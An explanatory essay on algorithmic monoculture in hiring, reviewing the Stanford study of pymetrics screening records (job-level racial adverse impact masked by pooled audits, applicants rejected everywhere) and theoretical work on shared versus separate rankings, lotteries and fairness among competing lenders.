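Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. pymetrics designed the games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. One game tested willingness to take risks by having the player pop balloons. pymetrics kept the results and reused them if the person applied to another of its clients within 330 days.

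For each client, pymetrics had at least 50 people who already did the job there play the games, and used their results as examples of applicants to recommend. It used random profiles from its own database as examples of applicants not to recommend. The model it trained on these examples therefore learned how the client's chosen employees differed from other people who had played the games. It had no examples of people who had done the job badly.

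Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees would play the games. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an outside audit of pymetrics, calls these employees "top performers". Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence of how well the models predicted anyone's performance.

The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The result was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Some clients preferred three or five grades, but the researchers used two, as pymetrics advised.

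The records do not include employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. This assumption is probably right for most positions, but not all. They cite earlier research in which recruiters with smaller applicant pools shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

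The records run from December 2018 to December 2022. They contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers in 11 industries. More than half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from warehouse labour to director roles. Applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city. Most people (84%) applied to only one position, while about 534,000 applied to two or more.

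### Fair on average, unfair in particular jobs

Among applicants who gave their race, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar result.

BABL AI, the outside auditor, reached the same conclusion. It checked figures for 2022, the last year of the study, to comply with New York City's audit law. The figures combined all the models used that year by employers with a presence in the city, and the ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. BABL AI passed pymetrics in the audit but stated that it did not certify the model as free of bias.

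Both calculations treat many different jobs as one. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They recorded adverse impact only if a position failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will produce some large gaps by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
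|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate, relative to White applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

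The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, out of 1,746 in total. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

An example shows how the pooled figure can look acceptable. Suppose one vendor screens for four jobs, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
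|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| C | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| D | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| All four | 240 of 400 | 207 of 400 | 0.86 |

Job D fails the four-fifths rule badly, and a gap that large among 200 people is very unlikely to be chance. The other three jobs have smaller gaps, which bring the vendor's overall ratio to 0.86, so the vendor passes. But a quarter of the Black applicants applied to a job that fails, which is close to the share in the real data.

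Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If the tool recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants for the warehouse and 30 of 100 for finance, and 50 of 100 White applicants for each, its overall recommendation rate is 50% for both groups. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, told Smith (2026) in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that this was roughly what they had found. The published counts fit dilution better than cancellation. Only 4 of the 877 positions tested for White applicants showed adverse impact on them, so jobs that strongly favoured another group over White applicants seem to have been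 rare.

Pooling can even hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose the vendor recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for another. Both jobs fail, with a ratio of 0.75. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the first job, 80 of 100 White applicants choose the second, and the rest of each group choose the other job, the vendor recommends 54 Black applicants and 48 White applicants in total.

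An auditor has to check individual positions, because grouping them by occupation would not have revealed much. After the correction, 8 of the 48 computing positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, as did 16 of the 115 in business and finance and 2 of the 64 in sales. But when Bommasani and colleagues combined the positions within each occupation, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

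### What the racial gaps do and do not establish

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that the figure of 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact. Many of those applications succeeded, but news reports often presented the figure as the share of people who had suffered discrimination. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications. That is 29% of Black applicants' applications to those positions and 7.45% of all their applications.

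Adverse impact does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally effective but less discriminatory model. US law also would not have covered every position. Of the applicants who gave a country of residence, only about 35% lived in the United States.

Almost 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think they undercounted the harm because they left out affected people who gave no race and positions with too few answers to test. This is true of the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who do not.

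Nobody knows what caused the gaps, and Bana's co-author Dan Jurafsky says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that a disparity can't be fixed without knowing its cause. The models did not use applicants' names, race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bana told Smith that she had no causal evidence but guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. For instance, a person who has been poor may take fewer risks with the balloons. She also suspected the training examples, since a model built on a client's existing staff may reproduce that workforce's lack of diversity.

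The results for women depended heavily on which groups were compared. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 56 positions showed adverse impact on Black women, and those positions had received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Part of this increase comes from the method, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest rate among them, which makes the other groups less likely to reach four-fifths of it.

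### People whom every position turned down

Testing positions one at a time reveals racial gaps, but not whether the same people fail each time. Bommasani and colleagues could follow people from one application to the next because pymetrics had given every applicant a unique ID. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10%, or about 3,600, got no recommendations. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% got none. Most news reports quoted this second figure, which describes only about 21 people.

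The researchers compared these rates with the independence baseline, which they calculated from the selection rates of the positions each person had applied to. The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. The paper plots the baseline without giving its values. A statistical test ruled out chance, but in a sample of half a million people even a small excess would pass such a test.

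Some applicants got the same result twice because two employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Anyone who applied to both companies in a pair through the shared model got an identical score. Very few applicants were in that position, although *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the impression that scores are identical whenever two companies both use pymetrics.

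Most of the people with no recommendations had been assessed by several different models, but these all used the same stored game results and were all trained on random profiles from the same database. If someone played the games while ill or distracted, the poor results would have counted in every application they made for almost eleven months. An employer that added a second pymetrics model as a check would not have caught this, because both models would have used the same bad data.

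The excess may partly come from repeated applications to one company. The rates count positions, not employers, and the average employer had 11 positions in the data. The 1,746 positions also used only 555 models, so a person who applied for four jobs at one bank could have been screened by the same model four times. The paper does not separate such people from those rejected by four different companies.

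Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how good the applicants were. Some of the 3,600 may have been unsuited to all four jobs, in which case four careful recruiters would have rejected them too. The same difficulty arises with photographs and recordings that are hard for every system, but these applications have no correct answer, unlike recordings. A regulator can still investigate the racial gaps as adverse impact without first establishing who was qualified.

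The records also don't cover a person's whole job search. Some applicants may have found work at employers that didn't use pymetrics. But a recommendation only put an applicant in front of a recruiter, so many people with one or two recommendations may still have had no interview. Of the applicants who tried four positions, 90% got at least one recommendation, which contradicts the warning in HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* that a rejection by one company would probably be repeated at every other company with the same software.

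### A comparison with fictitious applicants

To find out whether people also fail everywhere more often than expected when employers do not share a vendor, Bommasani and colleagues turned to *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the three economists and their team sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 very large US companies and recorded how often an employer got in touch.

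The economists had not generally sent exactly the same résumé to several jobs. To approximate one person applying to several jobs, Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés that shared a name, race, sex and other details, such as whether the applicant was over 40 or belonged to a political club, though home addresses could differ. They then counted how many of these composite applicants had not heard back from any employer.

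| Applications per composite applicant | Number of composite applicants | Expected share with no contact | Observed share with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Across all the rows in the full data, the observed shares differed from those expected under independence by no more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single provider.

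The comparison is weak evidence. Kline and colleagues wrote the résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, so that any difference in treatment would come from the details they were testing. Those details had little effect. A distinctively Black name, for example, reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, according to the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to 'clear racial disparities' in job hiring*. Employers had little reason to favor the same applicants when the applicants were practically interchangeable, so their decisions should be close to independent. Real applicants differ in experience and ability, so employers would agree about many of them even if they shared no software.

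The two datasets differ in other ways, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The fictitious applicants applied only for entry-level jobs in the United States. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software too, from various vendors. The outcomes also come from different stages of hiring. Employers contacted only about a quarter of the fictitious applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half of the real ones. This is why 28.9% of the composite applicants with four applications heard from nobody, compared with the 10% of pymetrics applicants who got no recommendation. The baseline accounts for such differences in selection rates, but not for differences between applicants.

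A stronger test would follow the same real people through employers that use pymetrics and employers that do not, but no such data exist. The Kline comparison is good evidence that the baseline calculation works, but it is only weak evidence about how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

The pymetrics study also does not show whether the games are more biased than other ways of screening. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. In the pymetrics data, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the two studies used different measures. Stanford HAI states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the pymetrics study cannot support "increase" because nobody observed what the same employers would have done without pymetrics.

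### Running 939 applicants through 495 models

People who failed everywhere might simply have applied to the wrong jobs. Researchers can rarely test this, since nobody knows how an employer would have answered an application it never received. They could test it with pymetrics because its models always give the same output for the same game results. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through every applicable model. Because pymetrics had changed its computer systems over the years, this produced results for 939 applicants, each with outputs from 495 models.

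None of the 939 applicants was unacceptable to all of pymetrics's clients. Even the applicant with the fewest recommendations had them from 52 models, about 11% of the total, so the models were far from identical.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, though, and many of those 52 recommendations could have been for work in another country or an unrelated trade. The researchers therefore gave each person a more plausible range of models, made up of those that had actually assessed the person and any others that shared an applicant with one of them. If a woman applied to a bank, and another of the bank's applicants also applied to an insurer, her range included the insurer's model. The average range grew from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's range and counted how many people got no recommendation from any of them.

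The share of people left without a recommendation fell below 0.1%, or about one of the 939, once each person had tried 25 models. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Most applicants need far fewer, because the models recommend more than half of all applications. Those who need many are the minority who do badly in the games. In the real data, only 19 people applied to 20 or more positions through pymetrics, so hardly anyone in that minority could have got a recommendation by applying many times.

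The simulation is better evidence of correlation between different models than the observed rates are, because every draw is a separate model and repeated applications to one model can't explain the result. It can't show whether the models share a flaw or a correct judgement, since it uses the same game results and includes no data on who could do the work. The true number of applications could also be higher than 25, since two positions may use the same model and give an applicant no new chance.

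### The vendor and the critics

pymetrics no longer exists as an independent company. Harver (2022), a larger hiring-software firm, announced in August 2022 that it had bought pymetrics, which it called "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". When the study came out in May 2026, Harver did not respond to requests for comment from Fortune or the Financial Times. The data agreement had entitled the company to begin fixing any problems before publication and to have those efforts described in the paper. The paper describes none.

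The most detailed criticism comes from a recruiter's blog, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*. The recruiter accepts the finding about pooled data and advises employers to stop auditing only at company level, but objects that commentators turned a study of one game-based product into a verdict on all AI hiring. The Stanford paper opens by noting that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used software from HireVue, a different vendor known for video interviews, but the researchers had none of HireVue's data. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as résumé-reading software. The records also end in 2022, before employers had access to current language models.

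placementist goes too far in arguing that the problem of rejection everywhere "barely exists in the data". It points out that only 0.02% of applicants applied to ten positions. But about 3,600 people applied to four and got nothing, and the low number of repeat applications tells us how often people met pymetrics more than once, not what happened to them when they did. As a vendor gains clients, more people will meet its models several times.

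The blog's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a model that separates current employees from random players may learn who resembles the existing staff. The study doesn't show that such people do the job better. Bana told Smith that employers should regularly let a random sample of applicants past the first stage, whatever the software recommends, and see how they fare. An employer that did this could find out whether it was turning away people who would have been good at the job. If several of a vendor's clients did it, they could also find out whether the people every model rejects are unsuitable or just bad at the games.

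## Whether using different systems would reduce exclusion

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that using different systems would put more people in work, even when one vendor's models keep turning down the same people. Employers have a limited number of posts, and each worker can take only one. If 100 people apply for 90 posts, ten will not get one, whether the employers share a single ranking of the candidates or each use their own.

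Critics of shared systems worry that if one employer rejects an applicant, the others will too. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the competition changes as posts fill up. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate on the list, the next employer will hire the runner-up, who is now the best person left, even though it uses the same list.

### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job opening each. Firm 1 hires first, then Firm 2 hires whichever of the remaining two it prefers. We know nothing about how the firms rank people, so every order is equally likely.

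If the firms share a ranking, six orders are possible, and C gets no job in the two where C comes last.

If each firm has its own ranking, neither firm hires C in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking. Firm 1 hires A in two of its six possible orders, and Firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, so C loses this way in six combinations. C loses in six more when Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. Both firms put C last in only four of these 12 combinations. C can also lose by coming second on both lists. For example, if Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B.

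Using different systems would not reduce the number of applicants left without a job if the number of posts stayed the same. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that employers would have to raise their pass marks. Suppose ten employers between them have posts for half of all applicants, and their scores are random. If they share one score, the pass mark must let through the top 50%. If they use ten unrelated scores, each applicant gets ten chances, and the same pass mark would produce offers for almost everyone. To fill the same number of posts, each employer must accept only its top 6.7%.

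Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that in real hiring, employers who all pursue the same candidates may get in each other's way, leaving some posts unfilled. That would count against a shared system, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared system is more likely to shut out a whole social group. Ninety algorithms are less likely than one to all put a group's members at the bottom, but a group can lose every job without being at the bottom of any list, as C did. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If none is, a shared one cannot exclude a group, but a mixture could by bad luck. Real tools probably fall between these extremes, as pymetrics's did, with gaps in some jobs but not others. They add that discrimination may be easier to find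 in one ranking than in the combined effect of many.

### Who gets the jobs

A shared system can change who goes without work, even if the number of people without work stays the same. The rankings in the example above were random. Suppose instead that A is the best candidate and C the worst, and that a ranking becomes half as likely with each swap of neighbours needed to turn it into the true order. One person still gets no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. That person is A 14.3% of the time if they share one, and 11.6% of the time if each firm has its own, equally accurate ranking.

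Peng and Garg prove that this effect becomes very strong in a large market. In their model, each applicant has a true value, and an employer sees that value plus a random error. With separate evaluations, an applicant needs only one score above the pass mark, so only their best score matters. As the number of employers grows, the largest error in each applicant's favor becomes about the same size for everyone, so true values determine who gets hired. In the limit, the best applicants get all the jobs, even if each employer's evaluation is poor. With a shared evaluation, adding employers does not correct mistakes, because they all see the same error for each applicant.

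The proof assumes that very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, one wildly inaccurate score can decide who gets a job. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that, in that case, hiring through many separate evaluations approaches a pure lottery. The theorem also requires the employers' errors to be independent, but current language models make many of the same mistakes.

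With a fixed number of jobs, shared systems don't leave more people out of work, but they may still exclude more people by mistake. Peng and Garg conclude that a shared system is more likely to exclude people whom perfectly informed employers would have hired. Creel and Hellman made a similar complaint about accidental patterns in software, though here each mistake gives somebody else a job.

### When a better tool makes hiring worse

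Employers might still prefer a shared tool because it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can lead to worse hires overall. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each chooses between its own ranking and a shared one. Under fairly mild conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared tool that each firm would do better to adopt, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if neither adopted it.

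The three candidates can illustrate the theorem. Let A be worth 10 points to a firm, B worth 5 and C worth 0. Each firm's own ranking puts A first 57% of the time, and the shared tool does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses the shared tool | The other firm uses its own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the shared tool | 6.18 | 6.38 |
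| This firm uses its own ranking | 6.14 | 6.21 |

In each column the top figure is higher, so a firm does better with the tool whatever its competitor does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although they could have had 6.21 each by keeping their own rankings. The firm that hires second loses most of the benefit of the tool's accuracy, because it takes the second name from a list whose first name may have been a mistake. With a separate ranking, it would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

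In this example, the firms' total is highest, at 12.53 points, when only one firm uses the tool. At equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own choice of tool, the total is 12.36, about 1% less. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked how large this loss could get with any number of firms and tools. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) They proved that the equilibrium total is always at least half the best achievable total, and that no better guarantee is possible.

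The proof divides the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement into those an earlier firm would already have hired at the equilibrium and those still available when their firm's turn comes. If the first group accounts for at least half the total value, the equilibrium already secures that half. Otherwise, most of the value lies in the second group, and firms could get at least that much by switching to the tools they use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching at an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

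Hedden and Raghavan take this as evidence that a shared tool can do only modest harm if firms are free to abandon it. But the guarantee still allows half the value to be lost in the worst case, which is not very reassuring, although real losses may be much smaller. The proof also assumes that every tool is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as tools depart from this assumption, and disappears if there is no limit on how far they can depart. A tool that consistently undervalues a group can violate the assumption, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases that most worry critics. The theorem also concerns only the value of the people hired, so it doesn't help rejected candidates who want to know why they weren't chosen.

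### What applicants gain from a shared system

Applicants who get jobs can be better off when employers share an evaluation. Peng and Garg prove that everyone who gets a job then gets their first choice, because an applicant who clears the pass mark at one employer clears it at all of them and can pick. With separate evaluations, more people have to accept the one offer they receive. Hedden and Raghavan add that having several offers may help an applicant negotiate higher pay.

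Kim and colleagues' second simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this. In each of 1,500 simulated markets, 30 firms with one job each ranked 60 applicants. The more the firms' rankings varied, the less applicants liked the jobs they got, on average.

That average includes only the people who found work, and in every version of the market, 30 of the 60 applicants do not. A shared system gives some strong applicants a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job. Someone with savings might be more willing to accept that gamble than someone with rent due.

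Firms got the worst results when they shared a single model, as the theory predicts, because the applicants whom human raters had scored highest were less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the latest language model from each of several companies, rather than with the most varied set of models. The latest models made more similar mistakes than a random selection would have, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

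### Replies to the objection

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Kathleen Creel defends the concern about exclusion by drawing on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably object to its rules. She argues that people shut out by a shared screening system could reasonably object if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion without moving it to others.

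Creel requires that an alternative not move exclusion to other people. If exclusion means having no job, this is a problem, because with a fixed number of posts any alternative does move it to others. But Creel is concerned with an earlier stage, and counts people as having had a chance only if the software passes their application to a person. Hedden and Raghavan object that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview may give someone practice or confidence, and that human consideration might be valuable in itself. But they see little benefit in passing a first screening if the applicant never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

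Hedden and Raghavan's answer about the word "chance" is persuasive, but their argument from fixed numbers does not apply to interviews. As in Kim's first simulation, 20 firms can all interview the same 15 people or spread their interviews over many more, because one person can go to several interviews. Different screening systems can therefore reduce the number of people who get no interviews, even when they can't reduce the number without a job. An interviewer may also notice what the software missed. Hedden and Raghavan exclude this possibility by assuming that algorithms make the whole decision, because they reason that if the most extreme form of monoculture is harmless, milder forms probably are too.

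A related reply is that separate systems give more people some chance of a job, whereas a shared ranking settles everyone's outcome at once. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the results of separate systems can be just as predictable if their rankings and the hiring order are fixed. They also deny that intermediate chances are always fairer than certain outcomes. If merit entitles one candidate to a 90% chance of a job and another to a 10% chance, giving the job to the first outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

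Perhaps the more serious worry is that the same people will lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that separate systems can keep rejecting the same person even when their rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is still out of work. And if separate systems are better at identifying the strongest applicants, they may keep choosing the same ones.

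These examples show that variety doesn't guarantee turnover, but the assumption about decent algorithms is optimistic. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for almost eleven months. Someone without a job also has no recent performance for an algorithm to use. If a shared system underrates someone and nobody hires them, nobody finds out that the system was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this problem elsewhere in their paper, calling the failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

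In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms always chose the candidate who looked best at the time. Firms that started with separate information hired better people overall than firms that shared equally limited information, and by the end they had produced more of the evidence needed to identify the best candidates. The simulation assumed that every firm learns how every other firm's employees perform, which real firms seldom do.

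Jain and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. They ask how severely a bottleneck restricts access and how legitimate its criteria are, and they want people to have several routes to the things they value. On this view, a shared system can be objectionable even if it does not increase the number of people without work, because everyone has to pass the same test.

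Hedden and Raghavan respond to a similar concern about people's ability to improve their prospects. They argue that a shared algorithm can reward things people can change, such as education. Separate systems favour people who can apply more often, so application fees and spare time are bottlenecks too. In Kim's simulation, when firms ranked people at random, applicants who made 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who made one. When all the firms used one model, they were only about twice as likely.

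Counting vendors is a poor way to judge whether people have several ways to qualify. If twenty products all test reaction speed, an applicant with slow reactions is no better off than if there were only one. A single system that accepts any one of a test, a work sample or a record of experience may offer more ways to qualify.

### Where one person's success does not displace another

The argument from fixed numbers depends on three conditions: the number of places doesn't change with the method of choosing, each person can use only one, and the places get filled regardless. Hiring and university admissions roughly meet these conditions. Hedden and Raghavan think lending does too, since lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But lending fits them less closely, because a lender that dislikes its applicants can put the money elsewhere.

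Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a case where the conditions do not hold. Nothing prevents every jury from choosing the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

When a correct result for one person doesn't prevent a correct result for another, making systems' errors less alike can reduce the number of people whom every system fails. In medical diagnosis, for example, if three systems all miss a patient's melanoma, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis. If their errors fall on different patients, a second opinion is more likely to catch each mistake. Speech recognition is similar, because a product that understands one customer can also understand the next. The same applies to benefits that the law guarantees to everyone who meets certain criteria, since wrongly refusing one person doesn't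 free a place for another eligible claimant.

Some stages of hiring also have no limit on how many applicants can pass. The rejections that Bommasani and colleagues counted came from models that recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5. The objection therefore doesn't account for those rejections, but it does limit what we can infer from them about unemployment, since a person with no recommendations from pymetrics might have lost a job that someone else then got.

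### Different, combined and retrained models

Whether or not places are limited, using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Buying from different vendors doesn't ensure that, and neither does replacing software with recruiters, who can share biases too. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies in which hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

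Employers could also combine their systems. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which every employer used the average of all the employers' scores. This combined ranking led to the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse. Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel out. In the simulation, each employer's score had a typical error of 0.5, on a scale where candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 such scores has a typical error of 0.1.

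Averaging cancels much less of the error if the systems make similar mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average can't fall below about 0.35, however many scores are averaged. Employers would also have to pool data they now collect separately, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may be too expensive to be practical. A combined ranking should misjudge fewer people, but because every employer would use it, anyone it misjudges will face the same mistake at all of them.

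A vendor could also train its models so that they are less likely to all fail the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues study how to do this with one set of data. The simplest method is to divide the data and train a separate model on each part. If training on one part has a 10% chance of producing a model that misjudges a particular applicant, the chance that three separately trained models all do so is 0.1%. But each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so training three models may take three times as much data as training one.

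The alternative is to train repeatedly on all the data with fresh randomness each time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is replicable, meaning that two runs with the same random choices usually give the same answer about a person even if they use different data samples. Let *q* be the chance that one training run misjudges the person, *ρ* the chance that two such runs give different answers, and *k* the number of models. For most samples, the chance that all *k* models misjudge the person is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* at 5%, *ρ* at 1% and three models, this bound is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

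Replicable training needs a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data instead unless a vendor wants replicability for other reasons. Neither method helps people who are missing from the data altogether. The results are mathematical proofs, and the researchers have not tried the methods on a hiring system. Still, the results suggest that a vendor with many clients could deliberately give different clients different models.

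### Lotteries and accidental variation

Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue more generally for some randomness whenever machine learning helps distribute something scarce. Their argument, as Hedden and Raghavan explain, relies on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance.

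Suppose a shared tool wrongly rejects a good applicant at 20 employers, and each employer separately picks a random tenth of the people the tool rejects to interview. The applicant then has an 88% chance of at least one interview. If the vendor instead picked one random tenth and sent that list to all 20 employers, the chance would be only 10%.

A lottery requires employers to hold more interviews or give up some with people whom the tool ranked higher, and with a fixed number of jobs, anyone hired through it takes a place that another applicant would have filled. In return, employers learn about people they would otherwise never have met, which is also why Bana proposed letting a random sample through. They can focus on the kinds of applicants they know least about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study using a Fortune 500 company's interview and hiring data, in which an algorithm that gave extra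 credit to candidates with uncertain estimates selected a more diverse group than algorithms that selected the candidates with the highest estimates.

Some hiring software already scores identical applications differently, though by accident. For *Humanless Resources* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. Talenteria scored one CV, submitted ten times for a legal post, between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten applications would have failed. When Privacy International switched on such a pass mark in a second test, Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. On Manatal, a CV written by ChatGPT scored 55% on one attempt and 78% on another.

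The group tested free trial versions with a handful of CVs, and Talenteria has since changed the underlying model. Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that AI scoring can vary and added that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not respond.

Hedden and Raghavan mention unpredictable algorithms as one reason a shared system need not give everyone a fixed result. But this variation is a poor substitute for a lottery. An employer that runs a lottery decides who may enter, sets the odds and can explain both to an applicant. Nobody chose the odds on Talenteria, and applicants had no way to know that the same CV might have passed on another attempt. The variation also helps only people who are close to the pass mark. In the first test, the technologist CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 on all ten attempts, so it would have failed every time with a pass mark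 of 6.

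## How fair lenders can add up to an unfair market

When lenders make different mistakes, a borrower wrongly rejected by one can still be approved by another, but some groups may benefit from this more than others, even when every lender passes a fairness test. Suppose 100 creditworthy people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the same two lenders. Each lender approves 50 people from each group, so both satisfy equal opportunity. The lenders' decisions are unrelated in group A, but in group B they approve the same 50 people.

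| Creditworthy applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by Lender 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved by Lender 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved by both | 25 | 50 |
| Approved by only one | 50 | 0 |
| Approved by at least one | 75 | 50 |

An auditor would find no gap between the groups at either lender, yet 75% of group A can borrow, compared with only 50% of group B. Even if lenders have a fixed sum to lend, so that one person's loan displaces another's, the groups can get unequal shares of the money.

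Lenders might agree more about one group for ordinary reasons. If people in group B have short credit histories, both lenders will judge them on the same few records, including any errors in those records. Longer histories would give the lenders more to disagree about.

### Equal opportunity in a market

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) works out how large this gap can be. In its model, a lender can see a borrower's traits and group, but not whether the borrower deserves a loan. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if its false negative rate, β, is the same in both groups. The market as a whole is fair if the same share of deserving borrowers in each group gets at least one offer. In the example, these shares differ by 25 percentage points.

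When everyone applies to both of two lenders, the share of a group's deserving borrowers that both reject is β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂. Here β is the rate at which a lender rejects deserving borrowers, σ = √(β(1 − β)) is the standard deviation of its decisions about them, and ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions. If both lenders satisfy equal opportunity, each lender's β and σ are the same for groups A and B, so the gap between the groups is σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|. In the example, each σ is 0.5 and the correlations are 0 and 1, so the gap is 0.25.

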